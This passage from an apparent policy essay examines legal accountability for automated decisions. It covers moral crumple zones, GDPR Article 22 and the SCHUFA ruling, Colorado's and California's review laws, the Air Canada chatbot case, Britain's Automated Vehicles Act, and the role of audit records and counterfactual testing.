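Other reviewers are held responsible for more than they could control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described them in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

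One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The indicator showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators acted on this mistaken belief and received much of the blame.

Blame can also be partly deserved. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while driving itself. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of drivers, whose job was to watch for rare failures in a car that mostly drove itself.

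Baum and colleagues mention the same crash and call the driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. They count it as an advantage of human involvement that someone is easy to find. Elish's cases show the danger in this, because the person nearest to the machine is easy to find whether or not they could have prevented the harm, and a court or newspaper may then look no further.

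The same person can be a nominal reviewer for years and then become a crumple zone. A referee who signs a hundred AI drafts a week is convenient for the agency as long as nobody complains. When one of those drafts proves disastrous, the signature identifies the referee as the person who decided. Before punishing the referee, a forum should ask who set the workload and whether the referee could have refused it.

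### Green's objection to oversight rules

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies require. The policies can then do harm, because a government can answer criticism of a faulty algorithm by saying that a human has the last word. The Wisconsin ruling on risk scores is open to this objection, because judges may keep using the scores and it is hard to check what determined a judge's decision.

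One reply is that Green's evidence counts against weak rules and in favor of stricter ones. A rule that merely requires a human signature lets an agency gain legitimacy with little effort. If the agency also had to give its reviewers time, evidence and real authority, it would be paying for an actual review, and the software might save less money than the agency had hoped.

Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to examine both the justification and the evidence. This would put the burden on the agency rather than the reviewer.

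Agencies could fairly easily test whether reviewers catch errors in AI drafts. Airports test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary bags. A benefits agency could plant errors in the AI drafts from closed cases and count how many its reviewers notice.

The reply fails if reviewers miss most of the planted errors even with plenty of time and good training. Stricter conditions would then make the review more expensive without making it a real check on the software. The agency would have to stop using the software, or admit that the software decides and defend that openly, and either would be more honest than keeping a reviewer for appearances.

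### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company has an incentive to add a person who just signs off on them. European data protection regulators tried to close this loophole in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

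The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a different loophole in December 2023. A German bank had refused someone a loan after getting a low score from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court rejected this argument, which would have left the applicant with nobody useful to question, since the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

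The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

SCHUFA makes a nominal reviewer less useful to companies, because a bank employee's signature is no longer enough to show that the employee made the decision. But the court did not say how strongly a bank must rely on a score for the score itself to count as the decision. If a bank refuses 95 percent of applicants with low scores, its employees might be following the score without checking it, or they might be reading every file and finding that the score is usually right.

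Article 22 permits automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Companies that rely on a contract or on consent must still let people obtain human intervention and contest the result.

The Dutch data protection authority has fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking this article. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October 2026, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, cutting off their income from Uber, and had permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about these decisions.

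Uber has since stopped the practices and has appealed the fine, which a court may reduce or cancel. If the fine stands, other companies will have a stronger financial reason to pay people to review deactivations properly, because such review is expensive but would cost few companies as much as €825 million.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the existing contract exception, a driver or borrower can argue that automation wasn't necessary because an employee could have made the same decision. The proposal would remove this argument by allowing a company to automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. If several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to use the least intrusive one.

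The Commission's proposal kept the right to obtain human intervention after a decision. Its main effect would therefore be to move people from making decisions to hearing complaints about them, which is the role the accountability argument supports most directly. The quality of that review would also matter more, because in many cases no one would have looked at the file before.

The Commission has proposed the change, but Article 22 keeps its present wording until the European Parliament and the Council adopt a common text. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, was a draft for national governments to negotiate over.

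### Colorado's test of meaningful review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets out most of the conditions for a real review. The governor signed it in May 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. If software materially influences a decision that goes against someone, they can ask for "meaningful human review".

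The reviewer must have training and the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it. This doesn't require the company to reveal its source code.

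The definition sets no minimum time, but nobody could consider primary evidence in 1.2 seconds. The act also leaves a gap before the review begins, because it does not count a tool as automated decision-making technology if an individual uses it solely to summarize, organize or draft information for human review. In *Tickner v Chapman*, the Australian minister went wrong by relying on a summary. A similar summary by software might fall outside the Colorado act, even if it left out the most important fact.

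A company owes a review only if the software influenced the decision, which is difficult to prove. The state's interim draft rules of October 6 would presume influence if the decision-maker looked at an output about the person and reached a consistent result. A company could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that someone independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer may agree with an accurate tool simply because both are right.

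Crenshaw's objection is sound for a single case. Suppose the software is wrong in 6 percent of cases, and a careful reviewer corrects every error and changes nothing else. The reviewer will agree with it 94 percent of the time, and has a 29 percent chance of agreeing 20 times in a row but only about a 0.2 percent chance of agreeing 100 times in a row. A reviewer who has signed thousands of such outputs without changing one is almost certainly not reviewing them.

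The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) therefore went too far when it argued in earlier comments that regulators should ask whether a reviewer can override the output, not whether they routinely do. The Cigna doctors would have passed that test, since they could have approved any claim. Companies could better meet Crenshaw's objection by having reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the output, so that agreement between the two would count in the company's favor.

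Crenshaw also argues that the statute requires only a trained individual with authority to override the decision. This reading leaves out the primary evidence, the bar on defaulting to the system's output, and the information about the system. Without these, the Colorado test would require little more than employing someone with the right job title.

The act's largest concession to companies is that they must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase it doesn't define. NetChoice, a trade association for online businesses, wants what counts as reasonable to depend on the number of decisions, the size of the organization, the cost and the supply of qualified reviewers. The first factor is odd, because a company that automates more decisions would have a better excuse for reviewing fewer of them.

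Whether human review seems affordable depends largely on how regulators calculate its cost. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and takes half an hour, each review costs $30, which is trivial compared with the loss of a job. For an employer that rejects 100,000 applicants, reviewing every rejection would cost $3 million. But the employer has to review a rejection only when the applicant asks. If applicants asked as often as Medicare Advantage patients appeal, 11.5 percent of the time, the cost would be $345,000.

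MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that Colorado's August draft reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, so that a company would normally owe a review. This exception is sensible because a person who has lost their home can't wait for a dispute about the company's budget to be settled.

People may still find it hard to tell what kind of review they got. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) includes a sample notice telling a student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome" of a scholarship decision. That would be true if the reviewer had read the case carefully, but a company might say the same if the reviewer had only clicked to approve the decision. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a summary of comments that Kerry Thornhill filed in October, asks that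 companies keep records, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered.

Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation first (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). In discrimination cases, the act divides fault between developers and deployers. It also largely exempts organizations covered by the federal health-privacy law HIPAA, except when they act as employers. These organizations include health insurers, so the Colorado test probably wouldn't apply to bulk denials like Cigna's.

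### California's rule on firing and discipline

California's SB 947 is narrower than the Colorado act, but it requires a human check even if the worker doesn't ask for one. HR Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 over its "unfocused notification requirements" for even innocuous tools. He signed SB 947 on September 30, 2026, and it applies from July 1, 2027.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) bars an employer from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that relies primarily on one must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If that reviewer can't corroborate the output, or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. In this respect the reviewer has more power than Colorado's reviewer, because the employer can't overrule their conclusion and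 use the output anyway.

The statute's weakness is that a reviewer may corroborate an output with the same data that produced it, instead of using personnel files, witness interviews or other supporting information. Suppose a warehouse system recommends firing a worker because her scanner was idle for 40 minutes. A manager could corroborate the decision by finding the same 40 minutes in the scanner log. If the worker had stopped to help an injured colleague, a conversation would have revealed it, but the statute doesn't clearly require one.

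Earlier versions of the bill seem to have required more. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described a requirement of "independent verification" in *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). In the summer, the California Hospital Association's *SB 947 (McNerney, D-Stockton)* listed an "independent investigation" among the bill's requirements. When the legislature passed the final version, the senator's office mentioned only "verification" in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026). The statute also doesn't require the reviewer to be trained or to understand the system's limits.

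The amendments also narrowed who benefits. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that lawmakers replaced "worker" with "employee", took account deactivations out of the main provisions and dropped workers' right to sue for damages. California law generally treats ride-hailing drivers as independent contractors, so SB 947 would probably not protect drivers like those who won in Amsterdam.

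Employees get one advantage that the Amsterdam drivers also had. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. If a proper review costs $30, an employer that expects to be penalized for fewer than 6% of its violations would save money by skipping reviews, though it would also risk punitive damages in court.

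Many larger employers will have to meet a second standard. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California's privacy regulations on automated decisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and that SB 947 leaves them in force. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The manager who looked only at the scanner log might satisfy SB 947 but still not count as involved under these regulations.

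## Holding developers and deployers to account

A careful housing official can reverse the decision to refuse Taylor housing, but can't repair the background-check software that flagged her and has no budget to compensate her for months without a home. The company that built the software can repair it, and the agency that relied on it can compensate her. Premise 3 of the accountability reply would be false if such organizations, when held legally accountable, gave people everything a human decision-maker does.

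The proposal has a lot in its favor. These organizations chose to use the software, decided how strict it should be, and keep whatever it saves. They can also fix many errors at once. If poor name matching causes 2,000 wrong refusals a year, a developer who fixes the matching prevents all 2,000 the next year, while a reviewer who hears 500 appeals can correct at most 500. The law already holds organizations responsible for their employees' mistakes. If a clerk sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the bank has to replace it, and the customer doesn't have to pursue the clerk.

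Liability also encourages companies to take care. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the state's bill on AI defenses, argues that liability gives companies a financial reason to invest in testing and monitoring, and that immunity would remove that reason.

### Which errors each can prevent

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In Taylor's case, the screening company could have avoided the confusion by matching people on more than a name. The agency may not have known how the matching worked, but it could have called Taylor before refusing her. Only the agency could decide whether a conviction should bar someone from housing.

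Developers are usually best placed to prevent faults that recur across customers, such as unrepresentative training data, because they can compare complaints from all of them. Deployers are better placed to prevent errors that come from old records, an overly strict cutoff, or using the product on the wrong people. If a developer tests a hiring tool on warehouse workers and an employer uses it to choose nurses, the employer should answer for the results, unless the developer advertised the tool for that use.

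Making only developers or only deployers liable would weaken the other group's incentives. If only deployers had to pay, a developer would have little reason to reveal a flaw that might cost it a sale. An agency would gain nothing by checking a flag before acting on it if only developers were liable.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline would not reduce a fare after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied within a week, but the airline refused the refund.

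In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" that in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity", a phrase that news reports have misattributed to the airline. Rivers held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

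Moffatt won without anyone establishing how the chatbot worked. The tribunal could also hold the airline's failure to provide evidence against it. Air Canada's contract defense failed because it didn't produce the terms it relied on, and Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because the airline offered no evidence of what the fare would have been. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay, so Moffatt needed a forum with power over the company more than an employee to talk to.

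The forum was also unusually cheap. Moffatt had no lawyer, the fees came to $125, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. In an ordinary court, a lawyer could easily have cost more than the claim was worth. Moffatt could also point to a false statement. Most people turned down for a loan by a bank's software have received no promise, so they would need some other legal ground.

### What claimants in California and Colorado still have to prove

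The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since applied the tribunal's principle to civil claims generally by barring the defense that an AI system acted on its own. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense, so the law probably changes the outcome of few cases.

Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The final statute expressly allows all three. This is fair to a lender whose software refused someone because a credit bureau had sent the wrong file. But allowing evidence about foreseeability restores part of the responsibility gap, because a company that can't argue that its system acted alone can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do.

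Claimants must still prove the rest of their case, which in a negligence claim includes a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose an agency tests its software thoroughly and then uses it to replace officials, cutting wrong decisions from ten in a hundred to six. Adopting the software was probably reasonable, so the six people might get no damages. Each of them would still deserve to win an appeal, because an appeal depends on whether the decision was right, not on whether the agency was careful.

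Strict liability, which makes an organization pay for harm whether or not it was careful, would compensate all six. But if it applied only to software, it could discourage agencies from using software that is more accurate than their officials. If an agency owed $1,000 for each wrong decision by software and nothing for one by an official, it would pay $6,000 in damages per hundred cases decided by software. It would pay nothing if officials decided those cases, even though they would harm four more people. The agency would have to owe the same compensation for both kinds of error to remove this incentive.

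Under Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which also defines meaningful human review, a court divides fault between the developer and the deployer when someone proves that a decision influenced by software was discriminatory under state law. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. Under this rule, the employer that used a warehouse tool to hire nurses would answer for that choice.

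When a court divides fault among defendants, the claimant may not recover the full loss. Suppose a rejected applicant loses $100,000, and the court puts 70 percent of the fault on the employer and 30 percent on the developer. The new act doesn't make each defendant liable for the whole amount, so if the developer is bankrupt, the applicant can collect the remaining $30,000 from the employer only if existing law does.

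The act also stops either company from using a contract to pass on the cost of its own discrimination. Otherwise, a developer with a popular product could make every customer promise to cover its losses, and would have less reason to test for bias. Both companies may still buy insurance, which also weakens that incentive, though an insurer can charge more to a company with a bad record.

These rules cover only discrimination, so they wouldn't help someone like Taylor, whose problem was mistaken identity. Other parts of the act would give her some reasons, because they require the deployer to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days. Colorado lawmakers dropped other ways of holding companies to account from the state's 2024 law, including a duty of care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, risk-management programs and impact assessments (Dupree and Bates,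 2026, *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*). Those requirements would have made companies look for faults before anyone was harmed.

### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act moves responsibility from a person to a company more completely than the American laws do. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) describe a scheme in which every authorized self-driving vehicle must have a company responsible for how it drives. The company must be competent, of good repute and financially sound, and it is listed on a public register. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat is a "user-in-charge", who is not criminally liable for the way it drives. That person must still be fit to drive, keep the car insured and take over when the car issues a valid request.

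The immunity can continue after the software hands over control. Under section 47 of the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), if the car returns control a second before a collision that no careful driver could have avoided, the person has committed no offense. Someone who ignores a proper request to take over normally loses the immunity once the time allowed has run out. The law is therefore meant to punish people only for what they could have avoided, which would protect them from becoming moral crumple zones.

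A car also doesn't qualify as self-driving under the Act if someone has to watch the road and be ready to intervene. So a company can't get its car authorized as self-driving and then rely on the person in the seat to catch the car's mistakes. Under a similar rule for unemployment appeals, Nevada would have to either let referees really decide the appeals or answer for the software's rulings as its own.

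This system is not expected to be fully in operation until the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in September 2026 under the older rules for private hire cars. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that a licensed driver must be ready to intervene and stays legally responsible even while the software drives. This is a cautious way to begin, but it puts the driver in much the same position as the one in Uber's fatal crash in Arizona.

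Under the Act, the government can send a company an interview notice that requires it to produce an employee, either a particular person or someone with a particular kind of job, to answer questions on a stated subject. The company must take reasonable steps to ensure that the employee can answer the questions it should expect. This would prevent it from sending someone like Vallor and Vierkant's airline desk agent, who knows no more than the passenger. Prosecutors generally can't use the answers against the employee who gave them, unless the employee lied, so an engineer has less reason to hide a mistake.

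The sanctions are also strong. The government can order the company to change its conduct or compensate road users, impose a penalty linked to its turnover, and suspend or withdraw authorization for the vehicles. A suspended car with ordinary controls can go back to having a human driver, but an agency that depends on one system for all its rulings would struggle to keep issuing them during a suspension. Agencies that automate decisions could keep a similar fallback by retaining enough trained staff to take over.

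The Act is less useful as a model for giving reasons and hearing appeals. A cyclist injured by a self-driving car can't issue a compensation order, because only the government can. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, insurers will pay civil claims from other road users. Money may be most of what the cyclist needs, but someone wrongly refused a benefit needs the decision changed, because it may affect years of future payments.

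Driving also has an agreed legal standard. A self-driving car commits an infraction if it does anything that would be an offense or incur a penalty charge if a person did it. A law on benefits could likewise treat a refusal by software as unlawful whenever the same refusal by an official would be. It is harder to decide how accurate the software must be before an agency may use it. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles, proposes that self-driving cars should match careful and competent drivers. This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. By analogy, an agency would have to compare its software with a careful official who has enough time, not with its overworked staff.

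### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes producers strictly liable for defective products and now counts software, including AI, as a product. Someone who suffers harm has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. The directive also removes a €500 threshold and a ceiling on liability, as *EU Product Liability Directive 101* notes. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and its rules apply to products that reach the market after that date.

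The directive covers personal injury, including medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property and data. Under its recitals, which explain the binding articles, neither discrimination nor pure economic loss (a financial loss that doesn't result from an injury or from damage to property or data) triggers liability by itself. Someone can therefore claim under the directive if faulty software in an insulin pump gives them an overdose, but not if faulty software wrongly refuses them a loan or benefit, even if they lose far more money.

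How the directive applies to health insurance is less clear. A patient whose illness got worse after software wrongly refused a treatment has suffered a personal injury. But the patient would still have to show that the software was defective and that the refusal caused the injury, and a doctor or the insurer's own policy might be to blame. An insurer that had only bought the software would usually not be liable under the directive, which is aimed mainly at those who make, import or substantially modify products.

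Refused applicants can also seek compensation under the GDPR if an organization breaks its rules, including those on automated decisions, and causes them material or non-material damage. But a lender can follow all those rules and still misjudge an applicant. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove. It might have helped some of these applicants, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

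The EU's strictest liability rules do not cover most of the decisions the accountability reply concerns. Even where they apply, claimants get money rather than a new decision, and they learn any reasons only through litigation.

### Blame spread over many hands

The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, with government officials in mind. Software adds more contributors. In a case like Taylor's, one company might supply the court records, another might match them to names, and a third might build the agency's computer system. Within the agency, managers might write the policy and an official might send the letter. Each could truthfully point to something another did wrong.

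Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with this. It can call to account the organization itself, the person at the top, every member equally, or each person for their own contribution. Corporate liability takes the first approach, and its great advantage is that Taylor doesn't have to find out who did what inside the agency. But it works less well when the contributors belong to different organizations, because she may have to sue several of them without knowing which one made the mistake.

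The law could require the deployer to pay first and recover the developer's share afterwards. The agency chose its suppliers and has contracts with them, so it can investigate their faults more easily than Taylor can. The rule would also protect her if a supplier went bankrupt. It could be harsh on a small employer that bought a defective tool in good faith, although one that couldn't afford the risk could insure against it or use simpler software.

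### Fines as a cost of business

A company may also decide it is cheaper to pay for errors than to prevent them. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 treatments worth $3,000 each. If patients appeal as often as those in Medicare Advantage do, and every appeal succeeds, the insurer pays for 115 treatments and keeps $2,655,000 it owes to the other patients. To remove the profit, each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer about $26,000. In general, the payment has to equal the gain from an error divided by the chance of having to pay for it.

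Individual claims rarely produce payments of that size. A regulator can set a penalty that takes account of people who never complained. Linking penalties to turnover, as the British act allows, makes them harder for a large company to ignore. The power to suspend a system may be an even better threat, because a company can't treat losing its product as a small extra cost.

Public agencies are harder to deter with damages, because the money comes from taxpayers or from a budget meant for people like the claimants. People falsely accused of fraud by Michigan's MIDAS system sued the state in 2015, but the Michigan Supreme Court did not confirm until 2022 that they could seek damages for due process violations. The state then agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement compensated people for a serious wrong, but it came years after the state had taken their money, and the officials who approved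 the system did not have to contribute.

### Named senior managers

One way to reach those officials is to make particular managers personally liable. Britain did this in finance after the 2008 crisis. A parliamentary commission on banking standards found that senior bankers had avoided learning about problems and, when they couldn't plead ignorance, claimed that everyone had been party to the decision. The commission called that claim the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the detective novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

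Since 2016, British banks have had to state in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank therefore has to decide in advance who will answer for a failure.

TSB, a British bank, shows how this can work with software. In 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer platform, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed the platform's supplier properly. He was responsible for supervising the people who wrote the software, whether or not he wrote any of it himself.

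Personal liability could make scapegoats of senior managers instead of front-line reviewers. It is fairer to hold a manager liable than a reviewer, as long as the manager has the authority to question suppliers, hire more staff or delay a launch. Tetlock's research suggests that managers may also build up paperwork to show that they took reasonable steps. A regulator would have to check whether those steps reduced errors.

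The Automated Vehicles Act uses personal liability more narrowly. Each company must nominate someone, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company commits an offense by lying about safety or withholding information, the nominated person is guilty too, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Other senior managers are guilty only if they consented to the offense or connived in it. The banking rule is better on this last point, because a manager who avoids asking about a fault may not have connived in hiding it but has hardly taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

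### When nobody considered the case

A named manager at the housing agency could explain to a regulator why the agency bought the background check and how well the agency had tested it, but probably couldn't tell Taylor why she was refused. Tasioulas raises this objection to relying on the people who install a system.

The objection is weaker if someone considers her case once she complains. That person can examine the evidence and either adopt the reasons for the refusal as the agency's own or reverse the decision. Liability could give the agency a reason to employ such people. If each unjustified refusal left uncorrected after a complaint costs the agency $5,000, and a half-hour review costs $30, reviews pay for themselves if they correct at least one such refusal in every 166 complaints. The agency would also have a reason to give its reviewers enough time and evidence, because it would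 still lose $5,000 whenever a careless review missed an unjustified refusal.

Used in this way, liability supports human review instead of replacing it. Liability and later review may be enough for a refused loan or a benefit that the agency can pay in arrears. They are not enough for an eviction or a week in jail, because a later review can't undo either and money is a poor substitute. In those cases, someone has to consider the person's situation before the decision takes effect.

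## Records and audit trails as a substitute

An official who decides 200 files a day won't remember Taylor's six months later. If a court asks about the refusal, the official can only reread the file and guess. Software can store the data it received, the version that ran, the rule it applied and the result for every applicant. A court or auditor might therefore learn more about a refusal from a complete audit trail than from an official's memory. If so, the institution might not need a human decision-maker to explain its decisions, which would weaken premise 3.

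### What a useful record contains

Organizations usually keep the evidence used in a decision and the result. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that they less often keep the step in between, including who applied which rule to what material. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, tell how far anyone may rely on it, work it out again (or see why that isn't possible), and challenge it.

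Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. Here they are with invented answers for Taylor's refusal:

| Question | What the record might contain |
|---|---|
| 1. What did someone claim, and who claimed it? | The screening company reported that Taylor had a drug conviction. |
| 2. Why was the matter in doubt? | The court record has her name but a different middle initial. |
| 3. What evidence did the decision-maker use? | The flag, the court record and her application. |
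| 4. Who or what decided? | The software recommended a refusal, and a named official adopted it. |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | The agency refuses anyone with a drug conviction in the past ten years, and this one was four years old. |
| 6. What was the result, and how long does it last? | A refusal for this housing program, until she applies again. |
| 7. What does the result not establish? | That Taylor committed a crime. |
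| 8. What has to stay true for the result to stand? | The conviction is hers, and no court has overturned it. |
| 9. Can someone work the decision out again? | Yes for the name match, using the stored software version, but not for the official's judgment. |
| 10. Where can she challenge it, and on what grounds? | Before a hearing officer within 30 days, on grounds that include mistaken identity. |

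The second question might have prevented the mistake, because an official who had to write down the different middle initial might have checked whose conviction it was. The seventh could protect Taylor later if another landlord learned of the refusal and took it as proof of a criminal record.

Brandes tested the questions on real records produced under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict a user's content. The platforms also send a version to a public database. Brandes took 25 statements from 25 platforms, had a language model grade them, and checked the grades. In 18 of the 25, no free text explained why the item had broken the rule. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and users receive information about appeals that the public database leaves out. Still,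 requiring a company to fill in a field evidently doesn't guarantee that it will give a reason there.

Automatic checks can find blank fields in a record but can't tell whether its entries are true. Brandes took an invented record of a split decision and rewrote it to make the decision look unanimous, and the altered record passed every check. Only a second record that the decision-maker had not written could have exposed the change. In a survey of 100 practitioners that Brandes cites, some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

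### Why a log is not a justification

Suppose the log shows that at 9:14 the software compared Taylor's details with a court record and scored the similarity at 0.87. The agency treats any score above 0.80 as a match, so at 9:15 the software sent a refusal. This explains the refusal, but the log contains no argument that 0.80 is high enough, or that a conviction justifies refusing someone a home. An auditor can use the log to confirm that the agency followed its rule, but not to determine whether the rule is defensible.

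The agency could ask a language model to write the missing argument when Taylor complains, but American courts distrust reasons produced this late. Brandes explains that they judge an agency's action on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones, so the grounds must be in the record from the start. Having the model write them at 9:15 would solve the timing problem, though a model's stated reasons may leave out what actually determined its output.

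A good record can also document a bad decision. In another of Brandes's invented cases, a system was supposed to flag certain changes to a clinical trial if researchers made them after enrollment began, but it wrongly flagged a change made before the study had started. The record was truthful and complete, so anyone who compared the dates could find the mistake without interviewing the people involved. The strongest argument for audit trails is that they let a stranger check a decision years later, provided that a stranger with the power to correct it reads them.

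### Running the decision again

A stored model also allows a test that a human decision-maker does not. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, calls it counterfactual interrogation. The person affected changes a detail of their case, reruns the system and sees whether the result changes. That person chooses which detail to change, whereas the company chooses in the counterfactual explanations that companies offer.

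In Stewart's example, Maria, who is 58, applies for a job and a hiring system scores her application 0.42, below the pass mark of 0.60. She has 30 days to ask for access. The employer must then let her test the same version of the model that rejected her, because a newer version might treat her differently. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. When she changes her name instead, it rises to 0.58. She sees the scores and her ranking, but not how the model works.

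Maria has grounds for an appeal because the new graduation year took her past the pass mark. The employer must justify the difference to an independent adjudicator. Stewart would also allow an appeal if a change that shouldn't matter moved her by more than 15 percentile points, or by more than five if she was already close to the pass mark. Three or more changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination would also be enough. Regulators could adjust these numbers.

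The test shows what the model responds to, but somebody still has to decide whether the response is legitimate. A graduation date of 2011 makes Maria look younger, but it also makes her résumé unusual, because it puts a long career before graduation. The employer might say that the model responded to this and not to her age. Even proof of age discrimination wouldn't show that she was the best candidate.

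Stewart would limit each person to 50 queries and estimates that testing for the standard protected characteristics takes 10 to 15. The limit of 50 is enough if the system always gives the same application the same score. If scores vary by chance and Maria runs each version ten times to get a reliable average, she can test only five versions, including the original.

A company could also cheat by making the system behave well whenever it detects a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart proposes unannounced testing by regulators and penalties for companies that treat test queries differently.

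Investigators can do something similar with people. Since 1968, American fair-housing testers have sent landlords applicants who differ in race but are otherwise alike. This can show that a landlord discriminates, but not what the landlord would have done with Taylor's own application if one fact had been different.

Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, people who got access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and those who got none succeeded in 1 of 11. Once people had access, the quality of the explanation they had received made almost no difference. But these numbers can't show that access caused the success. As Stewart acknowledges, lawyers may decline cases they can't prove, and people with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. The coding is also a problem because, in borderline cases, Stewart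 counted people as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are already closer to winning.

### Records of what AI agents do

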